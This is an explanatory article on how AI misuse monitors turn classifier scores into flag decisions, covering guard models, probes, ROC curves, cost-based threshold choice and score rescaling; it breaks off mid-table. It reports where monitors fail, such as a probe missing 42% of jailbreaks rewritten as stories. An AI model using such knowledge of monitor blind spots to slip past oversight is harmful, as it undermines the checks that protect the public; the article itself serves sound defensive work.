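# Calibration and Threshold Choice for AI Misuse Classifiers

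## How a misuse monitor turns a score into a decision

Companies that offer AI models to the public run automated checks, such as misuse monitors, on what users ask and what the models answer. A misuse monitor has three parts: a classifier, a threshold, and an action. The classifier gives each piece of text a score, and a higher score means it rates the text as more likely to be harmful. If the score is at or above the threshold, the monitor "flags" the text and the system takes the action.

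Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training methods are not robust enough on their own, and they give this as the reason for adding monitors to Google's Gemini models. A monitor can still stop an exchange after an attacker has gotten the model to answer.

A student of computer security might well ask a model to explain how attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, and so might someone planning a break-in. Kramár and colleagues use nearly the same request as an example of a harmless question that looks like an attack. The classifier gives the text a score, say 1.8. If the threshold is 3.09, the monitor lets the exchange through. If the score were 3.4, the monitor would send the exchange to a reviewer or the user would receive a refusal.

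A monitor's input may be the user's request, the model's reply, or both. *HaloGuard 2.0* monitors replies but also takes the request as input, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

### Where the score comes from

The score often comes from a guard model, a language model trained or prompted to classify content as safe or harmful. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. The model receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the assistant's. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The score is the probability that the first token will be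 "unsafe". IBM's guard model instead answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether there is a risk. *Granite Guardian* (2024) refines this score by adding up the probabilities of all the likely first tokens that contain "yes", regardless of capitals or spacing, and doing the same for "no".

A probe costs far less. While a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest version is linear:

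score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the average activation over the tokens of the text, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes x anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's small sum. The more elaborate probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted error of 2.64% on their tests, compared with 2.04% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. They estimated that the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

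An operator can also ask a language model for a rating. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with its Claude models. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of the conversation it has just had, including the kind of harm, if any, and a priority score for human review. With Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between two monitors, so it may differ from the share of real misuse caught.

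Some prompted models, such as the Gemini classifiers in Kramár and colleagues' comparison, return a verdict without a score, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

A misuse classifier's score often isn't a probability of harm, even if it runs from 0 to 1. It only needs to be generally higher for harmful text than for harmless text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that many guard models confidently classified the word "unsafe" as unsafe when it was the whole input, although it contains no request.

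### What happens at the threshold

The monitor in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) produces a new probability after every token of a reply, so it needs a rule for turning those probabilities into a decision. A single threshold would flag replies for isolated spikes, while a rule that requires a long run of high values could never flag a harmful answer of two words. *HaloGuard 2.0* therefore flags a reply if one token crosses a high threshold or two in a row cross a lower one, and the flag stays on for the rest of the reply.

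OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm and, in a separate field, a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Under that policy, a developer might filter the content, send it to a human reviewer, or act against the account.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), on safety filters for Bangla-language models, sets out a complete policy. The system refuses a request if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Below that threshold, it sends the request to review if the classifier is unsure, meaning its most probable label has a probability of 0.55 or less. It allows all other requests. A second setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe requests and will accept more false alarms.

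Blocking is the bluntest action, and Anthropic built the input and output filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) to do it. A gentler action is to pass the request to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests that the classifiers flagged in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The company set these classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests; they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's help pages, users can switch off the automatic hand-over, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Switching it off changes the action without changing the classifier or its threshold.

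A monitor can also send an exchange to a slower, better classifier to be rechecked. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that can do this, or can instead report the flagged text, interrupt it, or steer the model elsewhere.

The actions a monitor can trigger depend on when it produces its score. A monitor that scores each token can stop a reply partway through. Claude's self-assessment comes after the reply, and Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the resulting flags go to offline review and do not block anything.

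### A running example

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. At this share, called the base rate, the service handles 1,000 harmful exchanges and 9,999,000 harmless ones each day. The scores of harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful exchanges follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 3. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

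With the threshold at 3.09, about 0.1% of the harmless curve and about 46% of the harmful curve lie above it. Each day the monitor flags roughly 10,000 harmless exchanges and 464 harmful ones, and it misses the other 536. The standard measures follow from these counts:

- True-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful items that the monitor flags: 464 / 1,000 ≈ 46%
- False-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless items that it flags: 10,000 / 9,999,000 ≈ 0.1%
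- Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful: 464 / (464 + 10,000) ≈ 4.4%

So a reviewer who opens the day's flags finds about 22 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, even though the monitor leaves 99.9% of harmless traffic alone. The general formula, with π for the base rate, shows why:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A harmful exchange is 464 times as likely to trigger a flag as a harmless one, but harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so most flags fall on harmless exchanges. If one exchange in 100 were harmful, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 82%. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, its precision would be 99.8%, so a developer who looked only at the test set would greatly overestimate precision in deployment.

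Real harm can be rarer still. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic used a language model to scan the chats for harmful biological content. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, about one for every two million chats, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The case shows how little may remain once false alarms and tests are removed, though contractors are not the general public and the number of harmful chats the scan missed is unknown.

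Raising the threshold improves precision at the price of missed harm:

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Harmless flagged per day | Harmful flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 227,000 | 841 | 0.4% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 10,000 | 464 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 16% | 317 | 159 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.3% | 3 | 23 | 89% |

Each row gives an operating point, the pair of TPR and FPR that a threshold produces. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold (the letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a phrase from wartime radar engineering). In the example, writing t for the threshold and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the curve consists of the points

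FPR = 1 − Φ(t), TPR = 1 − Φ(t − 3)

A classifier that guesses at random has a straight diagonal ROC curve. A better classifier's curve bends towards the top left corner, where TPR is high and FPR is low. Neither TPR nor FPR depends on the base rate, so the curve alone is not enough to calculate precision.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve as a single number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the difference between two such scores is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983. More than 95% of this monitor's flags are wrong, but its AUROC would still look excellent because it averages over many thresholds that no operator would use.

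The model is invented, and it is also idealised, because real harmless traffic does not form a single bell curve. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so its FPR depends on the kind of prompts users send. The share of attacks it missed varied even more, from 2.4% on one collection of known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) to 42% on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Real attackers also change their wording when a monitor blocks them, but the harmful curve in the example is fixed.

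### Calibrating, sharpening and choosing a threshold

People who work on monitors do three different things to scores and thresholds, and often use the same words for them.

Probability calibration adjusts scores to match the fraction of items that are harmful, so 20% of the items scored 0.2 should be harmful. In the running example, about 1.2% of the exchanges that score almost exactly 3.09 are harmful, so a calibrated classifier would output 0.012 instead of 3.09. For a raw score of 4, it would output about 0.15. The 4.4% above is higher than 1.2% because it covers all exchanges that score 3.09 or more.

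Sharpening applies an increasing function that pushes scores towards 0 and 1 without adding any information about the text. One such function turns a raw score of 2 into 0.01, 3.09 into 0.5 and 4 into 0.97. A score of 0.97 looks like near certainty that an exchange is harmful, although 85% of the exchanges with a raw score of 4 are still harmless.

Choosing a threshold determines which scores lead to action without changing the scores themselves. The usual vocabulary obscures this, because "calibration" can mean either choosing a threshold or turning scores into probabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibrated classifier thresholds" to mean choosing thresholds to reach a refusal rate of 0.1% on a public set of conversations. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its scores may need "recalibration" when the underlying model changes,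 and a developer might respond by moving a threshold. Many papers also call the data used to set a threshold a "calibration set", whether or not anyone has turned the scores into probabilities.

The mix-up matters in practice when a team changes the scores without adjusting the threshold. Suppose the invented service flags everything that scores 0.5 or more. The monitor catches 464 harmful exchanges a day with the sharpened scores, where 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 3.09, but only 58 with calibrated scores, where 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of about 4.57.

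## Where the best threshold lies according to signal detection theory

In the running example, a threshold of 3.09 catches eight times as many harmful exchanges as one of 4.57, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones a day, compared with about 24. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful exchange than to flag a harmless one. Signal detection theory provides a way to convert that judgment into a threshold. Radar researchers did much of the early work because they had to tell real signals from noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out the mathematics in 1954, and psychologists began applying it to human observers the same year.

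### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless exchange and C_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Take one exchange, and let p be the true probability that it is harmful, given its score. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of letting it through is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

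p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and rearranging this gives a cut-off for the probability:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The best cut-off is 0.5 only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that the library's default of 0.5 is most likely not the best choice for the task at hand. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can be right to refuse even if it is probably legitimate.

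An operator who works with raw scores needs the rule in another form. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. In the running example, it is the height of the harmful bell curve divided by the height of the harmless one, which works out as exp(3x − 4.5) for a score of x. Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the probability of harm, with π for the base rate:

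p / (1 − p) = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

Putting this into the inequality above gives the likelihood-ratio rule. Flag the exchange when

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

Both forms flag exactly the same exchanges.

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the required ratio is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. Setting exp(3t − 4.5) equal to 10 gives a threshold of t = (4.5 + ln 10) / 3 ≈ 2.27. At that threshold, the FPR is 1.2% and the TPR is 77%. The monitor should therefore flag any exchange whose probability of being harmful is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001. About one flag in 150 would be correct.

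Every other threshold leads to a greater loss, even though this one makes the monitor look terrible. The table gives the daily loss in false alarms, with each miss counted as 1,000 false alarms.

| Threshold | Harmless flagged per day | Harmful missed per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 668,000 | 67 | 735,000 |
| 2.27 | 117,000 | 232 | 349,000 |
| 3.09 | 10,000 | 536 | 546,000 |
| 4.57 | 24 | 942 | 942,000 |
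| No monitor | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

At these costs, the default probability cut-off of 0.5 (a threshold of 4.57) is barely better than having no monitor.

An operator can also use the rule in reverse, to find how many false alarms a miss must be worth for an existing threshold to be best. The likelihood ratio at 3.09 is about 118, and 9,999 / 118 ≈ 85, so 3.09 is the best threshold for someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 85 false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is much worse than that would do better with a lower threshold.

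The best threshold can also be found from the ROC curve, whose slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold. The curve is therefore steep at high thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls. The best operating point is where the slope equals the required ratio, here 10. Near that point, raising the threshold enough to lower the FPR by 0.1 percentage points also lowers the TPR by about 1 point. The classifier then flags 10,000 fewer harmless exchanges and misses 10 more harmful ones, and these effects balance if each miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If the slope at the current threshold is above 10, lowering the threshold improves the overall result, and if it is below 10, raising the threshold does.

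### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

The cost rule needs two costs and a base rate, and an operator may not know any of them. In 1933, the statisticians Neyman and Pearson worked out how to choose a test without them in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, such as one that rejects a true hypothesis no more than once in a hundred times. They did not expect a test to reveal whether one particular hypothesis was true.

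For a misuse monitor, the hypothesis is "this exchange is harmless". Rejecting it when it is true is a false alarm, and accepting it when it is false is a miss. The operator fixes the FPR and then looks for the rule with the highest TPR at that rate. That rule again flags the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios. This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, often called the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Neyman-Pearson lemma*).

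Suppose the operator may flag 0.1% of harmless traffic. Flagging a given score uses up some of that allowance, depending on how common the score is among harmless exchanges, and catches some harm, depending on how common it is among harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is the harm caught per unit of allowance. The operator should therefore flag the scores with the highest ratios first and work down until the allowance runs out. Any other rule with the same FPR would replace some of those scores with lower-ratio ones and catch less harm. In the running example, this allowance gives a threshold of 3.09 and a TPR of 46%, which no other rule using the same scores can beat.

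All this assumes that a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, which is true for two bell curves of equal width. If the harmful curve were one and a half times as wide, the ratio would rise again as scores became very low, and the best rule would also flag anything below about −7.2. Scores that low would almost never occur, so the operator would lose almost nothing by ignoring them. A real classifier could have a worse version of the problem if, for example, its highest scores went mostly to security students who paste in attack code to ask how it works. The best rule would then let the highest scores through but flag some lower ones, which no single threshold could do.

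An operator who fixes the FPR doesn't have to state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the choice still implies an answer. An FPR of 0.1% is the best choice if a miss is as bad as 85 false alarms and one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. If only one in a million were harmful, the same FPR would be best if a miss were as bad as about 8,500 false alarms. Neyman and Pearson did not claim that mathematics could settle how to weigh the two errors. They cited Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and the ethical views of the day, and that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

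### How costs and base rates move the threshold

In the running example, the best threshold is 1.5 plus one third of the natural logarithm of the required ratio. Each tenfold increase in the ratio therefore raises the threshold by about 0.77.

| False alarms that one miss is worth | Base rate | Required ratio | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 49% |
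| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 51% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 23% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.80 | 0.007% | 21% |

When harm becomes rarer, the threshold should rise, because the same flags would contain more false alarms for each catch.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the monitor handles a flag. If it sends a student's question about the Equifax break-in to a weaker model, the student probably still gets a useful answer, whereas a refusal gives them none. Suppose the switch to a weaker model is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. If nothing else changed, a miss would be as bad as 10,000 false alarms, and the best threshold would fall from 2.27 to 1.5.

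But the weaker model might also give an attacker some help, so a correct flag may not prevent all the harm. Elkan's general formula covers this case by replacing C_FP with the extra cost of flagging a harmless item compared with passing it, and C_FN with the extra cost of passing a harmful item compared with flagging it. If the weaker model's answer does half the harm, a correct flag saves 500 units instead of 1,000. The required ratio becomes 2, the threshold 1.73, the FPR 4.2% and the TPR 90%. A gentler action therefore justifies more flags, but fewer than its low cost to harmless users alone would suggest. Anthropic's choice to set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 cautiously and hand flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 is in the direction the formula predicts.

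People can easily get the costs wrong even when they know the amounts. Elkan found a mistake in the costs supplied with a well-known set of German credit data, in which refusing a good customer cost a bank 1 and refusing a bad one cost it 0. A refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money in both cases, so the two entries should be equal. The profit the bank gave up belongs in the entry for lending to a good customer, as a gain. The designer of a misuse monitor would make a similar mistake by crediting each correct flag with the harm it prevents and also charging each miss for the harm it causes, which counts the harm twice.

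The harm from an error can also differ from one item to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. By the same reasoning, a monitor should have a much lower threshold for questions about growing a dangerous pathogen than for questions about writing spam.

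The probability form of the rule is easy to misapply when the base rate changes, because the cut-off stays at 0.001 but each score now corresponds to a different probability. A score of 2.27 means a 91% chance of harm on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful, but only a 0.1% chance in the invented service. Elkan proves a formula for converting one probability into the other, assuming that only the proportion of harmful exchanges has changed, and that harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same as before.

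Some developers try to build the costs into the classifier by changing the mix of harmful and harmless examples in its training data. Elkan also derives the correct adjustment for this method. To make a cut-off of 0.5 have the same effect as a cut-off of 0.001, a developer would keep only one harmless example in a thousand. He advises against changing the mix for the two types of classifier he studied, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, because it has little effect on what they learn. He recommends training on the data as it is and applying the costs afterwards.

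### When nobody knows the cost of a miss

An operator can at least guess how much harm a missed spam message or insult does. For help with a biological weapon, the expected harm of a miss is the damage a catastrophe would do multiplied by the chance that the missed answer leads to one, and nobody has a good estimate of either. Suppose the damage equals that of 10 billion false alarms. A reasonable person could believe that one missed exchange in 10 million leads to the catastrophe, or one in 10,000, because both chances are so small. At one in 10 million, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the best threshold is 2.27. At one in 10,000, a miss is as bad as a million false alarms and the monitor should flag half of all harmless traffic.

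The base rate is also hard to estimate, as Anthropic's scan of contractor chats showed. The base rate and the harm from a miss affect the required ratio almost entirely through their product, so an operator who is unsure of each by a factor of ten may be unsure of the product by a factor of a hundred.

A tenfold error in estimating how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm roughly doubles the total harm from the two. If the operator assumes that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the truth is 10,000, the total harm is 1.8 times what it would be at the best threshold. If the operator assumes 10,000 and the truth is 1,000, it is 2.1 times. A thousandfold error is much worse, and errors that large are realistic for catastrophic misuse.

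The rule also assumes that the costs of errors add up, so the ten-thousandth false alarm of the day is as bad as the first. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, the 117,000 false alarms at a threshold of 2.27 would take about 1,200 people working eight-hour days. A service with 50 reviewers could not check most of them, and its real costs would rise sharply long before false alarms reached that number. The assumption also fails for a catastrophe that cannot be undone, because no number of avoided refusals makes up for it.

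The formula is still useful because it requires an operator to estimate the harm of a miss, and it shows when a threshold contradicts the operator's stated beliefs. But for the worst kinds of misuse, it cannot give a threshold that is reliable even to the first decimal place. An operator can reduce the problem by giving those topics their own classifier and threshold, so that a huge and uncertain estimate of harm doesn't determine how the monitor treats ordinary requests.

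### Sensitivity and criterion

The example so far has kept the classifier fixed and moved only the threshold. Signal detection theory has a separate number for each. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the harmless and harmful curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two centres to the threshold. Anyone who knows the TPR and FPR at one threshold can calculate both, if the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide:

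d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a share back into a position on the standard bell curve. In the running example, d′ is 3 at every threshold and c is the threshold minus 1.5, so c is 1.59 at a threshold of 3.09 and 0.77 at the cost-optimal threshold of 2.27. A positive c means a bias against flagging, and a negative c means a bias toward it.

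*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), on a model that judges photographs of damaged buildings, also uses a formula that calculates the likelihood ratio at the threshold from the false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR): exp(½ × [z(FPR)² − z(TPR)²]). For an FPR of 1.2% and a TPR of 77%, it gives a ratio of 10, the same as the cost rule. An operator can use the formula to find the cost ratio implied by a monitor's threshold without seeing any scores.

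Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while raising the sensitivity, d′, can reduce both. If a better classifier raised d′ from 3 to 4 and the operator moved the threshold to the new optimum, the invented service would have an FPR of 0.5% and a TPR of 92%. The daily harm from both kinds of mistake would fall from the equivalent of 349,000 false alarms to 127,000, which no threshold could achieve with the old classifier.

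Ordinary test results can hide whether a detector has poor sensitivity or a badly placed criterion. *FearCaut-Qwen* warns that if a test set contains many unsafe buildings, a model that calls buildings unsafe more readily can gain accuracy even though it distinguishes them no better, or worse. A good detector with a badly placed criterion can also look like a bad one. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in three wordings each, then gave them the same requests in fresh conversations. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same sensitivity, with d′ of 3.29 and 3.25. But Llama predicted refusal far too often (c = −0.86), and only 80.0% of its predictions were right, compared with 95.7% for Claude. GPT-5.2 had a much lower d′ of 2.40, but 88.9% of its predictions were right,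 more than Llama's.

### What prompts, steering and temperature change in language models

When developers find that a model refuses too few harmful requests, they often rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. If the model then refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just refuse more of everything.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested this with 72 system prompts. The prompts had eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each aim was written at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. Ten open-weight models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, responded to only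 28 to 30 requests because of the cost. A small language model labelled each reply without seeing the request or the prompt.

The aim of the prompt explained 29% of the variation in the criterion (c) that the other factors did not explain, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in sensitivity (d′). All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts, where c averaged 0.30, than under "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.55. For a model with a near-average d′ of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse, with c falling from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for prompts that added a rule for uncertain cases. Average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, with no statistically significant differences. It varied far more between models, from 0.98 to 4.08, although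 the highest value belongs to one of the models with very few requests.

The automatic labels are a weakness, since a person who checked 105 replies from the three proprietary models agreed with the label on only 69%. The analysis also counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, so d′ here measures how well refusals separate safe from unsafe requests, which may differ from how well the model recognises harm. The main result still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth used only the ten fully tested models, and when they compared all 13 on the same 28 requests. They didn't test guard models. If guard models respond to prompts in the same way, rewriting their instructions will often do little more than move the threshold, which an operator can do directly and with more control.

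Developers can also move the criterion inside a model. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how 44 open models decide whether a situation calls for action, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. They steered the models by adding a fixed direction to their activations, then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies. All four became more ready to act, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change for two of them. Accuracy on new questions rose by one to five points. Training the same models on correct answers raised their sensitivity and increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other tests.

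Whether moving the criterion helped depended on where it started. On other tests, models that had been too reluctant to act became more accurate, while most of those that had been too ready to act got worse or stayed about the same. One model that already acted in nearly every case where it should have lost about ten points, because the change could add little except false alarms. Similarly, a misuse monitor that already flags too much would get worse with any change that makes it flag more, even if the same change had improved a different monitor.

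Sampling temperature seems as if it should change only the criterion. A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and raising the temperature makes those probabilities more even without changing the underlying numbers they are calculated from. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered the prediction that temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 would move the criterion without changing sensitivity. He tested three small models on 8,000 trivia and general-knowledge questions at each of seven temperatures up to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in total. The "signal" was a correct answer, and the score was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer.

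The prediction failed because, although the criterion moved as expected when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the AUROC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15, and Cacioli had allowed for a change of at most 0.016. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one model's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34% over the same range. Cacioli explains the higher AUROC partly by the way a higher temperature spreads the scores out, which separates right answers from wrong ones better. A higher temperature also changes which answers the model writes, so the answers being judged are no longer the same. In a classic experiment on human observers, by contrast, the experimenter can change the rewards for right and wrong answers while keeping the tone or flash of light the same.

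Cacioli also tried cautious system prompts, but got a different result from Gupta and Tanwisuth. In his two instruction-tuned models, the prompts hardly moved the criterion but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks are too different. Cacioli measured how well a model's confidence tracks the truth of its answers, and his models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Still, his result means that a developer can't assume a new prompt will leave sensitivity unchanged.

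The effect of temperature on a guard model depends on how the model produces its score. If the score comes only from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the first token, changing the temperature changes the scores but not their order. This makes no difference if the threshold is adjusted to match, as the next section explains. If the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, changing the temperature can change the reasoning and therefore the verdict on the same text. The operator then has to measure the TPR and FPR again, because the old ROC curve may no longer apply.

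## Why rescaling or sharpening scores does not improve the best decisions

An operator can multiply every score by 100, take its logarithm, or push it towards 0 or 1 without changing the best results the monitor can achieve. The same is true of any other change that keeps the scores in the same order. The operator only has to move the threshold to match.

### The result and its proof

A function g is strictly increasing if s < s′ always means g(s) < g(s′). Suppose a developer applies such a function to every score, and the operator replaces the threshold t with g(t). The monitor then flags exactly the same exchanges as before, because there are only two cases:

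- If s ≥ t, then g(s) ≥ g(t), so the monitor still flags the exchange.
- If s < t, then g(s) < g(t), so the monitor still lets it through.

The new scores rank the exchanges in the same order, so every threshold on either scale flags the same exchanges as some threshold on the other. TPR and FPR depend only on which exchanges the monitor flags, so the old and new ROC curves are the same. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a similar short proof for predictions of where points will fall on a map.

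If the curve is the same, so is the highest TPR at any fixed FPR. The AUROC is the same too, because it depends only on which of two exchanges has the higher score. The expected cost per exchange is

π × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP

Here the scores affect cost only through TPR and FPR. Rescaling or sharpening the scores leaves the operator with the same pairs of TPR and FPR to choose from, so the lowest reachable cost cannot change.

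Hughes-Oliver (2018), in *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms*, shows that the curve of precision against TPR also does not change when an increasing function is applied to the scores, provided that the same function is used for harmful and harmless items. Gong (2022), in *Studies on Classification Problems and Application in Consumer Lending Optimization System*, proves a more general version. If the threshold is transformed along with the scores, all four counts (harmful and harmless items, flagged and not flagged) stay the same, and so does the best value of any measure calculated from them. A developer who reports a higher maximum accuracy or F1 score after rescaling has therefore either changed something else or compared a badly placed threshold with a good one.

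### Sharpening the running example

A common way to sharpen a probability is to raise its odds, p / (1 − p), to a power a. As a function of p, this is

g(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The function is strictly increasing for any a above 0. It pushes scores away from 0.5 towards 0 and 1 if a is greater than 1, and pulls them towards 0.5 if a is less than 1. Temperature has the same effect on a guard model whose score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". A temperature of T raises the original odds to the power 1/T, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares them.

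Suppose the invented service uses the true probability of harm as its score, and a developer then squares the odds. An exchange with a true probability of 0.78 now scores 0.93, and one with a true probability of 0.15 scores 0.03. For an operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best cut-off before sharpening was about 0.001, or odds of 1 to 1,000. Squaring changes those odds to 1 to 1,000,000, so the best cut-off becomes about 0.000001.

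An operator could easily forget to move the threshold from 0.001, because it came from the costs of the two errors and those costs haven't changed. But the cost rule compares 0.001 with the true probability of harm, and the sharpened score is no longer that probability. The table shows the result, with the daily cost again measured in false alarms.

| Scores | Cut-off | Raw score at the cut-off | FPR | TPR | Daily cost |
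|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.001 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 349,000 |
| Sharpened (a = 2) | 0.000001 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 349,000 |
| Sharpened (a = 2) | 0.001 | 3.42 | 0.03% | 34% | 665,000 |
| Softened (a = ½) | 0.031 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 349,000 |
| Softened (a = ½) | 0.001 | −0.04 | 51% | 99.9% | 5,140,000 |

If the cut-off stays the same, sharpening the scores makes the monitor miss 662 harmful exchanges a day instead of 232 and nearly doubles the cost. Softening the scores is far worse, because the monitor then flags half of all harmless traffic, and the cost is about five times that of having no monitor.

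The problem would not have appeared at a cut-off of 0.5, because 0.5 means odds of 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. The further the cut-off is from 0.5, the more a change of scale moves it, and rare, serious harm requires cut-offs very close to 0.

The same thing happens with real classifiers. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compared two models on one dataset, a naive Bayes model with an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUROC of 0.67. They averaged each model's loss over the whole range of possible costs, under three rules for choosing the threshold:

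| Rule for the threshold | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
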